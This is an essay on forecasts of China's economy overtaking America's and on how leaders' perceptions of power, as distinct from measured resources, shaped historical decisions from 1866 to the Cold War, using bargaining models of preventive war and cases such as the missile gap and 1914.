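If forecast Chinese growth or inflation is lowered by one percentage point, China's economy passes America's more than 20 years later. Correcting an 11 percent overstatement of the economy's size, as large as the one Rhodium alleges, delays the date by about six years. Any exaggeration in Chinese statistics therefore affects the predicted date more if it continues than if it has ended.

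Forecasters often hide these assumptions by simplifying them. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* for October 2026, for example, assumes that most countries' real exchange rates will stay where they were in August. That is sensible for a forecast of the next year or two, but extending the projection to 2040 means assuming that the yuan will neither regain its lost value in real terms nor fall further.

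Even if China passes the United States, it may not stay ahead. Bloomberg Economics expected in 2023 that China's lead would be small and temporary. Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued in 2022 that Chinese growth would average 2 to 3 percent a year until 2050, enough for China to become the largest economy but never to lead by much. Goldman projects that the American economy will grow faster than China's from the 2050s, by 1.4 against 1.1 percent a year at first and 1.2 against 0.5 percent by the 2070s. It still puts China ahead in 2075, at $57 trillion to $51 trillion in 2021 dollars.

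## Perceived power and material power

China's economy is larger than America's by one measure and smaller by another, so leaders in Washington and Beijing can look at the same statistics and disagree about who is ahead. Scholars of international relations have long argued over how much beliefs about power matter. Some explain what states do by material power, meaning resources such as output, weapons and population, and others by perceived power, meaning how strong leaders or publics believe a state to be.

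Perceived power can differ from material power for years, so researchers need to study what people believed about a state's resources as well as count its steel and soldiers. Until 1961, many American officials believed the Soviet Union led in missiles, although the United States had probably been ahead since 1959.

### The case for perception

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit new information to what they already expect. Leaders tend to read mixed evidence about a rival as confirming their existing view that it is weak or strong. Jervis also thought that beliefs change more when contrary evidence arrives all at once. Economic growth of a few percent a year is therefore less likely to change leaders' view of a rival than a lost war or a satellite launch, which can overturn an old belief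 within weeks.

Germany's view of Russia changed abruptly before the First World War, as William Wohlforth showed in *The Perception of Power* (1987). German officials respected Russian strength until Japan defeated Russia in 1905, and then became contemptuous of it. *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, by Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, quotes the new foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, as saying that "Russia knows that she stands no chance in war against us". By 1914 German leaders were alarmed again. Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, warned that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany would then cope.

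Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, told a foreign ministry official that even with French support Russia would be weaker than Germany and Austria until 1917 or perhaps 1918. Moltke thought Germany was still roughly a match for its enemies in 1914, and both men expected the balance to shift in Russia's favour within a few years.

Measured resources and Wohlforth's evidence on beliefs give nearly opposite histories of the balance of power between 1905 and 1910. The Correlates of War project, an academic data collection, combines figures such as population, steel production and troop numbers into a score for each country. A study using those scores found the great powers in rough balance in 1905, with the advantage passing to Britain, France and Russia by 1910. Wohlforth's evidence suggests that people at the time saw the balance as most disturbed in 1905 and only beginning to recover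 in 1910.

Wohlforth took the same approach to the Cold War in *The Elusive Balance* (1993). He used many original Soviet sources to trace how leaders on each side judged power and how those judgments changed. He argued that tension rose when power seemed to be shifting but the two sides disagreed about how much influence the shift should bring.

Aaron Friedberg argues in *The Weary Titan* that British leaders around 1900 failed to understand the early evidence that their country's industrial, financial, naval and military power was eroding. Between 1880 and 1900, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from about 23 to 18.5 percent, while Germany's rose from 8.5 to about 15 percent. The leaders may have missed the decline partly because they relied on simple measures such as the "two-power standard", which required the Royal Navy to match the next two largest fleets combined. Britain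 could meet that test for years while losing ground in the industries that build ships.

Leaders can also misjudge whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a war. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argue that before 1914 European leaders thought attackers had the advantage, so each state tied itself tightly to allies whose quick defeat would have left it exposed. In the 1930s leaders thought defenders had the advantage, so they felt safe leaving others to resist Germany. Both beliefs were wrong, as defenders dominated the trenches of the First World War and Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. In a later reply to a critic, *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder stressed that they were explaining why European wars spread across the continent, not why they began.

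*Perceptions and alliances in Europe, 1865–1940* (Christensen 1997) discusses how to combine perceptions with the distribution of power. In 1866, near the start of that period, the French emperor Napoleon III misjudged the distribution of power itself. He stayed out of the war between Prussia and Austria, expecting a long fight between well-matched armies. Prussia won in seven weeks, and four years later it defeated France.

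### The case for resources

A state's resources limit what it can do, whatever its leaders believe, and events tend to expose mistaken beliefs. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars were essentially disagreements about power, which would make fighting a way of settling them. German leaders feared Russia in 1914, but the Russian army collapsed in 1917 and Russia left the war the next year. Evidence can also correct mistaken beliefs without a war, as satellite photographs did when they showed that the Soviet Union did not have the lead in missiles that many Americans had feared.

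If some leaders overrate their rivals and others underrate them, the errors may cancel out across many cases, and resources will still predict the general pattern. But errors cancel out only if they are independent, and beliefs about power often spread between governments. A single event, such as Russia's defeat in 1905, can lead several governments to misjudge the same country at the same time.

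Statistical studies have not found a stable link between resources and war. In 1972, J. David Singer and two colleagues found that an even distribution of power was associated with peace in the nineteenth century but with war in the twentieth. Another researcher found that an even distribution was associated with peace in both centuries, and a third found no relation.

Wohlforth thought that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. Singer's index of power concentration runs from 0, when all the major powers are equal, to 1, when one of them has all the power. For the First World War it was 0.208, close to its lowest value. Wohlforth recalculated it after cutting Russia's share of world power from 18 percent to 10 and giving the difference to Germany. The index rose to 0.244, close to its average of 0.250, so the war no longer appeared to have broken out when power was evenly spread.

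Wohlforth admitted that his percentages were somewhat arbitrary. A low figure for Russia is also more plausible for 1909 than for 1914, when German leaders were worried about Russia's recovery. Researchers can make almost any theory fit if they adjust the data only for cases that contradict it.

The dispute is partly about timing. The belief in a missile gap lasted about four years before satellite photographs ended it, but European leaders decided on war within weeks in July 1914. Resources probably predict who wins a long war better than beliefs do, while beliefs better predict when leaders start one.

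### How to find out what leaders believed

A belief can explain leaders' decisions only if there is separate evidence that they held it. Because beliefs are harder to observe than steel production, analysts may infer them from behaviour instead. But it is circular to infer that German leaders feared Russia because they went to war in 1914, and then to explain the war by that fear. If Germany had stayed at peace, the same reasoning would have led to the conclusion that its leaders felt safe.

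Archival studies look for that evidence in private letters, internal assessments and minutes from before the decision. Tessman and colleagues also set out a rule for how beliefs should change, and then checked it against documents. They started from the Correlates of War data for six European powers from 1871 to 1914. In most years, they calculated each country's strength in German eyes as a weighted average:

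perceived share = (1 − w) × last year's perceived share + w × this year's measured share

The weight w is how much leaders attend to new information. Tessman and colleagues assumed, based on psychological research, that people accept good news faster than bad and revise their view of themselves faster than their view of others.

| News reaching German leaders | Weight w |
|---|---|
| Germany has gained | 0.50 |
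| Germany has lost ground | 0.10 |
| Another country has lost ground | 0.10 |
| Another country has gained | 0.02 |

Suppose a country's measured share jumps from 20 to 30 percent and stays there. German leaders put the share at about 29 percent after three years if the country is Germany, but at only about 22 percent after ten years if it is a rival. Tessman and colleagues let beliefs jump to the measured figures after a major war or a change of regime.

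In the measured data, Germany catches up with Britain in 1903 or 1904. To find out when German leaders thought this had happened, Tessman and colleagues searched a four-volume English selection of German diplomatic papers. They found 52 comments on British power from 1904 to 1913. Of these, 41 fitted their model, in which Germany catches up seven or eight years later, and seven were ambiguous. As late as 1909, a German diplomat wrote that the fleet would never be strong enough to crush the British.

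That remark and several others concern the navy, while the index measures population, steel and soldiers. German leaders may have known that their economy was catching up and still thought Britain stronger because of its fleet. If so, they weighed power differently from the index and were not slow to notice change.

The model's account of Russia has a different weakness, because the model's own rule produces the sudden recovery. After an unexpected defeat, the model discounts the loser's military strength for four years, then phases out the discount over the next two. If the discount is one half, a Russian army that never changes appears to double in strength between 1909 and 1912, so only the documents can show whether Germans saw a sudden recovery. Of the 18 comments on Russia, 13 fitted the model's account.

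The documents also have limits. The German government published the original collection in the 1920s, partly to rebut the charge that Germany had caused the war, and papers that showed German leaders worrying about their neighbours suited that purpose. Officials also write to persuade, and a general who describes a growing threat may want a larger army.

### What leaders and intelligence services notice

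Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares how leaders and intelligence officers in the same government judged a rival. Both groups faced the same rival, so its resources cannot explain why their judgements differed. The book draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British judgements of Nazi Germany, and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

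Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how people judge a rival's long-term intentions. The first is that they look for actions a hostile state would be reluctant to take, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, because such a state could easily make friendly speeches. The second is that they watch the rival's weapons. The third, her own, is that attention is selective. Leaders rely on their own expectations and theories, and on vivid information such as impressions from personal meetings. Intelligence services rely on weapons inventories, because they have spent years learning to count them. The evidence strongly supported her explanation and gave mixed support to the others.

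Selective attention differs from ordinary disagreement. Suppose a hawk thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a rival is hostile, and a dove thinks 30 percent. The rival then sharply cuts its army, which both believe a hostile state would do 20 percent of the time and a peaceful one 80 percent. If both update by the rules of probability, the hawk's estimate falls to 50 percent and the dove's to about 10 percent. Yarhi-Milo expects that a hawk may instead dismiss the cut as a trick or a way of saving money and keep his original estimate.

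Yarhi-Milo did not test whether leaders or intelligence services were more often right. Personal impressions can mislead badly. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain believed he would keep his word. But Reagan came to trust Gorbachev through their summit meetings, while the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates were slow to recognize that Soviet policy was changing. The Princeton Alumni Weekly article *Keren Yarhi-Milo* says that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations. If so, a better estimate of a rival's forces may change the views of intelligence officers more than those of the president they serve.

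### Does feeling powerful make people feel safe?

Most theories of international relations assume that a stronger state feels safer. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Caleb Pomeroy (2025) argues that a sense of national power makes people rely more on gut feeling and existing beliefs, and so see more threats.

In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was six months from having a nuclear bomb. All read that there was a 10 percent chance the neighbour would eventually use it against them. Some, chosen at random, read that their country was much stronger and that an attack would have a 90 percent chance of stopping the programme. The rest read that the two countries were similar in strength and that an attack would have a 10 percent chance. Those told their country was much stronger rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a scale from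 0 to 10. This effect is small, about half the difference between men and women in the same survey.

A similar experiment on 1,434 Americans in 2024 included a group who imagined leading a weaker country. People who imagined leading a stronger country were more likely than this group to think the neighbour aggressive, but those leading an equal one hardly differed from it. In another survey, Americans given 20 seconds to answer were more likely to call China a serious threat than those with no time limit, which supports the idea that quick, intuitive thinking increases fear.

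Outside experiments, Pomeroy found that members of the Russian elite who thought their country's power was rising were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. If leaders generally think this way, a rising state may feel more threatened than a declining one, contrary to the usual argument for preventive war. *Hawks Become Us*, part of the same research, links a sense of national power with support for using force in five surveys.

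Powerful states might exaggerate threats for other reasons. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that power lets the United States pursue ambitious goals abroad, and that leaders inflate dangers to win support for them. Yin (2017) argues that citizens of a strong state are more confident of winning a war, so they check their government's warnings less carefully. Neither explanation can account for the results of Pomeroy's experiments, in which no government was trying to persuade anyone. But the experimental effects are small, and political incentives may explain more of what happens in practice.

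German leaders seem to have begun to fear Russia again at about the time they decided that Germany rivalled Britain. That timing fits Pomeroy's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Russia was rearming.

### What the public believes

Polls ask people directly what they believe, so researchers do not have to infer it from behaviour. Times Mirror's *The People, the Press & Politics* (1989) reported that most Americans named Japan as the world's leading economic power, though Japan's output was about half of America's at the time. Gallup's *Americans See China Crowding Out U.S. as Economic Leader* (2008) and *China Surges in Americans' Views of Top World Economy* (2011) found a similar belief about China. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reported a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace poll that asked about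 overall power and influence.

| Poll | Who answered, and how | Margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Mirror, January–February 1989 | About 2,000 US adults, face to face | 2 points | A majority named Japan |
| Gallup, February 2008 | 1,007 US adults, by telephone | 3 points | China 40%, United States 33% |
| Gallup, February 2011 | 1,015 US adults, by telephone | 4 points | China 52%, United States 32% |
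| Chivvis and colleagues, November–December 2025 | 1,500 US adults, online | 3 points | 47% said China was ahead or would be within five years |

Times Mirror's pollsters also telephoned 150 American opinion leaders and 100 foreign investors. Of the opinion leaders, 72 percent named the United States as the leading economic power. Only 8 percent of the Japanese investors expected Japan to take the lead over the next decade, and it did not. However, the 100 investors came from four countries, so if the groups were equal in size, that 8 percent was two of 25 people.

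The American public also overestimated China. In 2000, 65 percent of Americans named the United States as the world's leading economic power. By 2008 more named China, although its economy ranked fourth in the latest World Bank figures at the time. Gallup suggested that people might not know the rankings, or might be thinking of China's rapid growth and its large holdings of American debt. Pessimism about the American economy does not fully explain the change, because Americans were less pessimistic in 2011 than in 2008 and China's perceived lead had still grown.

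The 2025 poll is not directly comparable, because a country can lead in power and influence without having the largest economy. When asked about separate areas, 63 percent of respondents said China had a technological advantage and 42 percent an economic one, while most thought it had not surpassed the United States militarily. That 42 percent is below the 52 percent who named China in 2011, although China's economy has since grown from about half of America's to about two-thirds at market exchange rates. The different wording may explain some of the fall, but the public's beliefs have not followed the statistics closely.

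### Whose belief matters

Wohlforth's argument implies that the beliefs of the people who act for a state matter most. By that standard, the public's mistake about Japan mattered less than the opinion leaders' more accurate view. The public can still influence policy through elections and pressure on Congress. The Los Angeles Times article *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan* reported in 1989 that 70 percent of Americans thought foreign investment was bad for the country and that most wanted restrictions on Japanese imports. Business and government leaders worried much less about foreign investment.

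People can also believe a rival is ahead without fearing it much. In the 2025 poll, 62 percent did not expect to be worse off if China overtook the United States, and only 14 percent expected to be much worse off. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think the United States was the single most powerful country, and also more likely to expect their lives to suffer if China overtook it. The same was true of older people compared with younger ones. Pomeroy's theory would predict this pattern, but party loyalty and age could explain it even if feeling powerful had no effect.

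Chivvis and colleagues conclude that the public would probably not accept major costs to keep the United States ahead of China. But respondents were not asked about costs, and three-quarters said that American power abroad was important to them. People who expect little change in their own lives may also leave their leaders free to act on whatever they believe about China.

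## How mistaken estimates changed what states did

Leaders who believe a rival is about to overtake them can fight it, arm against it, make a deal with it or wait. Their choice depends partly on how fast they think the rival is growing, so a mistaken estimate can lead them to choose wrongly.

### The logic of preventive war

War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how a power shift can prevent a settlement. The rising state can promise to keep to today's terms, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding better ones, and no higher authority can enforce that promise.

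Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability p and a war later with probability p − d, where d is the size of the power shift. The winner of a war now keeps the prize in both periods, and losses from fighting are small enough to ignore, so fighting now is worth 2p to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will offer it only p − d in the second period, because the declining state could expect to win no more than that by fighting then. To keep the peace, the rising state must therefore offer at least 2p − (p − d), or p + d, in the first period.

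If p is 0.7 and the shift is 0.1, the rising state has to give up 0.8 of the prize now, which it can do. If the shift is 0.4, it has to give up 1.1, more than the whole prize, so the declining state will attack. A declining state that mistakes a shift of 0.1 for one of 0.4 will therefore start a war that a correct estimate would have prevented. The rising state could say that it is growing slowly, but it would have the same reason to say so if it were growing fast.

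In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later more than it fears an attack. Fearon adds that a rising state may be able to avoid war by giving up some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals gain some too.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) models a dispute that can continue indefinitely, in which war would destroy a fraction c of what is at stake. The declining state attacks if the amount its rival could win by fighting grows in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each state has received as much as it could win by fighting. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, this happens when d, the one-period increase in the rival's probability of winning, is greater than c ÷ (1 − c).

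| Believed shift (d) | The declining state attacks if war would destroy less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

Mistaking a shift of 0.1 for one of 0.4 changes the decision only if war would destroy between 9 and 29 percent of what is at stake. If war would destroy more than half, no shift is worth fighting over. A nuclear war would probably destroy more than that, which may be why inflated estimates of Soviet growth led the United States to build weapons rather than attack.

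Overestimating a rival's present strength has the opposite effect from overestimating its growth. If the declining state thinks its chance of winning now is 0.5 instead of 0.7, and still expects it to be 0.3 later, the smallest offer it would accept instead of fighting falls from 1.1 to 0.7. A state has the most reason to attack when it believes its rival is weak now but will soon be strong.

These models assume that states know how large the shift will be. *Peaceful Uncertainty* has them estimate it from past and present capabilities, and finds that power shifts still cause wars, but fewer than the earlier models predict. Declining states also have options short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models two states that are unsure whether their interests conflict. In this model, limited containment makes the rising state's friendly gestures more believable. These gestures can persuade the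 declining state not to attack, even if the shift is large.

### Shifts that nobody can see

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme, rather than economic growth. If a rival's investment is visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If it is hidden, the rival may be tempted to finish it and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its adversaries know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

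In the two-period example, suppose the shift will be 0.4 if the rival is secretly arming and zero if it is not. If the declining state assigns probability q to secret arming, it must receive a share of 0.7 + 0.4q now to prefer peace, which exceeds 1 when q is greater than 0.75. A state that attacked with q just above 0.75 would be attacking a rival that was not arming about one time in four.

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The US government believed Iraq was secretly rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but after the war inspectors found no active programme.

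### The bomber gap and the B-52

Fear of a bomber gap sped up an existing programme. In mid-1955, after weeks of conflicting reports about American and Soviet air power, the Air Force announced that it would increase the rate of production of its new B-52 bomber by 35 percent, according to Time, so that it would have 500 by 1958 instead of 1959. Boeing had already built about 30.

Congress wanted to spend more on the Air Force than the administration did. In 1956 Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 on and "may feel that he should attack", as quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). Senate Democrats proposed adding $1.16 billion for the Air Force to a defence budget of $34.9 billion. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, called the effort "phony" and said the Soviet Bison bomber was vastly inferior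 to the B-52, according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The Senate still voted for an increase of nearly $1 billion, or about 3 percent of the budget.

The U-2 photographs then helped the White House refuse Air Force requests for still more B-52s. But the force kept growing after fears of a bomber gap faded. In September 1961 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed 555 B-52s and planned for 630 in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The planned force was about three times the size of the Soviet heavy bomber force at its peak, even counting Soviet tankers. The mistaken estimate probably explains the earlier acceleration and perhaps some of the planes beyond the first 500. The Air Force would have bought most of the others anyway, because it needed to replace older bombers.

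### Why Kennedy built 1,000 Minutemen

The Soviet missile test and Sputnik had a larger effect. Bird and Bird write that the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. It also funded new science and engineering studies and helped more students attend college. This education spending was probably worthwhile whatever the Soviet Union was building.

Before Sputnik, Eisenhower thought 20 to 40 land-based long-range missiles would be enough. By early 1961 the plan was for 500 Minutemen, according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. The Minuteman was a new solid-fuel ICBM that could wait in an underground silo for years, so it would have been attractive even without a missile gap. But the fear of a Soviet lead made it much easier to get money for so many.

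Kennedy's first changes, in March 1961, mostly replaced some missiles with others. *Missile Hearings 16 May 1961*, a transcript of testimony to Congress, records that he cancelled two planned squadrons of Titan, an older type of ICBM, and postponed a version of Minuteman that would have travelled by rail. In exchange, the Air Force got three more squadrons, or 150 missiles, in silos.

The large increase came in September, the same month the intelligence agencies abandoned the idea of a missile gap. McNamara recommended 1,000 Minutemen by mid-1967, twice the number planned earlier. He did not believe the Soviets were ahead. He put their force at 25 to 50 operational launchers and thought Moscow was building at a deliberate pace rather than in a crash programme.

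McNamara argued mainly on strategic grounds. He wanted forces that could survive a Soviet attack, hit back at the remaining Soviet bombers and missiles, and still hold enough in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. He rejected a smaller force that could only destroy cities, because it could not limit the damage if deterrence failed and would do less to protect America's allies. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because it was almost certainly impossible and might provoke an arms race.

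Projections of Soviet missiles influenced McNamara's plan even though the count had fallen. He listed between 1,350 and 2,200 targets for 1967, and the whole range came from uncertainty about missile sites. He allowed for 400 to 1,100 hardened Soviet ICBM sites, meaning silos that could withstand a nearby explosion, though he noted that there was no evidence of any yet. He also wanted to match the most pessimistic Air Force projection, under which each side would have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964. The Soviet force turned out to be about a quarter of that size.

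He wrote that the number of Soviet missiles in the mid-1960s was hard to predict, partly because American decisions would influence it. Garthoff thinks most intelligence analysts missed this problem.

The military services wanted many more missiles than McNamara did. The Air Force proposed 2,600 Minutemen by 1967, and the head of Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000. LeMay, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, called McNamara's reductions unjustified in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961). General Maxwell Taylor told the president in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that the services considered the programme too small, while some of Taylor's own staff considered it too big.

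McNamara's calculations suggested that the extra missiles would add little. The services' proposals would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than his $31.3 billion plan. Under mid-range assumptions, either force would have destroyed 79 percent of the floor space in the largest Soviet cities in 1967, though the larger one would have destroyed 25 percent of hardened missile sites instead of 7 percent.

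The same reasoning could have supported a smaller force than McNamara's. In December 1963, budget director Kermit Gordon reported growing agreement that further additions served no useful purpose (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). He attached estimates of what different numbers of Minutemen, alongside the other American forces, would do in 1969.

| Minutemen | Soviet deaths (millions) | Soviet industry destroyed |
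|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 | 57% |
| 950 | 158 | 82% |
| 1,200 | 164 | 89% |
| 1,400 | 165 | 90% |

Politics also discouraged cuts. In a 1963 comment published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, an official who had argued for a smaller force stopped pressing the point because the saving would be small and he did not want to present "a target to Goldwaterism". He was referring to Barry Goldwater, the hawkish Republican senator who ran for president in 1964. The Democrats had campaigned on a missile gap, so proposing fewer missiles would have been awkward for them.

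McNamara could also have ordered 500 missiles and waited to see whether the United States needed another 500, which it could have added in roughly three years. He planned enough factory capacity to produce more than 60 Minutemen a month, and a missile would be working about 26 months after it was ordered. He described this capacity as insurance in case the Soviet Union built faster than expected, and he was confident that American intelligence would notice a faster buildup in time.

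The mistaken estimates therefore probably explain more of the rise from a few dozen missiles to 500 than of the rise from 500 to 1,000. The second increase followed from McNamara's strategy, pressure from the services and Kennedy's earlier promises. It looked less excessive by 1970, when the Soviet Union had even more ICBMs, although it may have built some of them in response to the American ones.

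### Calling Khrushchev's bluff

On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia, that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, he said that the speech was meant to influence Moscow, which was threatening Western access to Berlin, and that its other purpose concerned America's NATO allies.

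Bird and Bird write that the corrected estimate exposed Khrushchev's deception as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak. The estimate may have made American leaders firmer, but the speech came too late to explain Khrushchev's main concession, because on 17 October he had already dropped his deadline for settling the status of Berlin.

The speech may have mattered more for Cuba. It showed Khrushchev that the United States knew how few long-range missiles he had. JFK: The Last Speech, a website about Kennedy, describes a deliberately risky policy that Khrushchev announced to other Soviet leaders in January 1962, and treats the missiles he sent to Cuba that year as part of it. By mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers, while the United States expected to have 126 ICBMs and 96 missiles on submarines. The Soviets also had hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach the United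 States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory.

Khrushchev had other reasons for putting missiles in Cuba. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government, and it had placed missiles in Turkey. In his memoirs he said his main purpose was to defend Cuba, and added that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. The American overestimate had given him an advantage that his actual forces did not provide, and losing it probably made the Cuban plan more attractive. But he would have been far behind in long-range missiles even if Gilpatric had not made the speech.

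### Did economic overestimates change policy?

Alarm about Soviet growth in the late 1950s helped change American economic policy. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* suggests that Soviet growth was a major and perhaps decisive issue in the 1960 election, and partly credits modest measures under Kennedy for the recovery that followed. American output grew by more than 6 percent in 1962. If the fear of being overtaken encouraged those measures, the United States benefited from an exaggerated forecast of Soviet growth.

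Moynihan thought that the later figures did great harm by overstating the size of the Soviet economy, which distorted estimates of the threat. As a result, he wrote, in the 1980s "we turned ourselves into a debtor nation to pay for the arms".

The CIA estimated that the United States and its allies produced about three times as much as the Soviet bloc in 1960, 1970 and 1980, so its figures did not show the Soviet Union catching up. Reagan's military build-up continued after the agency published its finding that Soviet spending on new weapons had stopped growing.

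The United States could count Soviet missiles and submarines directly by satellite, so a smaller Soviet economy would have meant that the same forces put more strain on it. Some of Reagan's officials, including Herbert Meyer, already thought the economy was in worse shape than the CIA reported. People who expected Moscow to struggle to keep up had a reason to favour the American build-up.

Weapons estimates are a better candidate for the error Moynihan had in mind. The agencies overestimated Soviet missile accuracy and the pace of Soviet modernization, and both errors supported the case for new American missiles. But Reagan had campaigned on rebuilding the armed forces, and the government borrowed so heavily partly because he also cut taxes.

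Forecasts that Japan would overtake the United States had little effect on American trade measures against it. Japan agreed to limit its car exports in 1981 because American carmakers were losing sales and laying off workers. Its economy was then well under half the size of America's. In 1987 the Reagan administration put 100 percent tariffs on some Japanese electronics in a dispute over computer chips. The forecasts may have made such measures more popular, but complaints from particular industries were enough to produce them.

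### Germany and Russia in 1914

Germany in 1914 is the best-known case of a state going to war because it feared a rising rival. German leaders expected Russia's army to outgrow theirs within a few years. Fearon explains why Russia could not have calmed them with a promise. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Germany's ally Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Austrian and German leaders thought this would threaten the Austrian empire's survival. Russia would have had every reason to push once it could, so nobody proposed an agreement in which it promised not to.

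Fearon doubts that this preventive logic caused the First World War by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But he concludes that it made Berlin much more willing to risk war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, while the political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own.

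It is also not clear that Germany's estimate was wrong, since Russia's own war minister expected much the same shift. German leaders more clearly misjudged how destructive the war would be. If Germany expected its chance of winning to fall by 20 percentage points, Powell's condition makes war worthwhile only if it destroys less than 17 percent of what is at stake. A short war might have met that condition, but the one that followed killed millions of soldiers and brought down the German, Austrian and Russian empires.

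### Wars that began with an underestimate

Russia had fought a war ten years earlier because it underestimated Japan. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at 50 percent if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that these estimates added up to more than 100 percent. If Russia's was 95 percent, for example, the total was 145 percent, and a settlement acceptable to both existed only if they expected their combined losses from war to equal at least 45 percent of the value of what was at stake. Russia refused repeated Japanese offers of compromise and lost the war.

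Japan could not easily have corrected Russia's underestimate. It had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about its strength. Revealing Japan's war plans would have made them less likely to work.

When Hitler attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, German planners had badly underestimated how many divisions it could raise. According to the memoirs of the tank commander Heinz Guderian, Hitler told him that August that he would probably not have started the war if he had believed the figures Guderian had published on Soviet tanks. This is weak evidence because it is Guderian's own recollection and flatters him. Hitler had also wanted to conquer territory in the east since the 1920s, so a better estimate might have delayed the attack or changed the plan without preventing it.

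In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that Fearon's and Powell's models cannot easily explain why Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War. Both were weak but rising, and a rising state should prefer to wait. Underestimating the enemy can explain the 1941 cases, because a state that expects a quick and easy victory has little to gain by waiting.

### Britain and the German air force

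Britain first underestimated the German air force and then overestimated what it could do. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister the next year, told Parliament that Germany's air force was less than half as strong as Britain's in Europe and would still be well behind a year later. In March 1935 Hitler falsely told the British foreign secretary that Germany had already reached parity. That May, Baldwin admitted to Parliament that he had been "completely wrong" about the future, though he stood by his figure for the previous November. As with Soviet missiles, the estimate of current strength was more accurate than the projection.

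The historian Wesley Wark has traced Britain's low estimate of German air growth partly to mirror-imaging. British air officers thought that a good air force had to grow slowly so that training and organization could keep up, and they assumed that Germany would agree. In 1934 the British government planned to have 960 front-line aircraft at home by 1939. In May 1935 it raised the target to about 1,500 by 1937. The low estimate may have delayed Britain's expansion by a year, but an earlier start would have produced more of the slow, lightly armed aircraft that were soon out of date.

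By the late 1930s, British planners were instead overestimating the damage German bombing could do. They expected Germany to drop about 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days. They multiplied that by 50 casualties a ton, a figure based on a few raids in the First World War, and got 1.8 million casualties, a third of them deaths. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians during the entire Second World War. In 1938 the German air force was planning mainly to support the army and was poorly prepared to bomb Britain from bases in Germany.

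Fear of bombing was one of several reasons the British government agreed at Munich in September 1938 to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. The army was also not ready to fight in Europe, and Neville Chamberlain believed that Hitler's demands were limited. Powell argues that Britain's uncertainty was mainly about Hitler's aims. As the British learned more, they became surer that Hitler was an opponent they would rather fight than accommodate, and they went to war in 1939 although the German air force was still larger than theirs.

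The exaggerated German threat probably helped to delay the war by a year. Historians still argue about who gained from the delay. Britain used the time to equip its squadrons with modern fighters and finish a chain of radar stations, while Germany gained Czechoslovakia's weapons and factories.

### Errors that changed nothing

Most mistaken estimates probably had no visible effect. Garthoff lists at least eight American intelligence errors about Soviet forces in the 1950s besides the bomber and missile gaps. American agencies underestimated Soviet military spending, manpower, medium bombers and uranium supplies at various times. They overestimated submarines, fighter aircraft and, later in the decade, manpower, and they predicted an aircraft carrier force that did not appear. He judges that none of these errors had an important influence on national policy.

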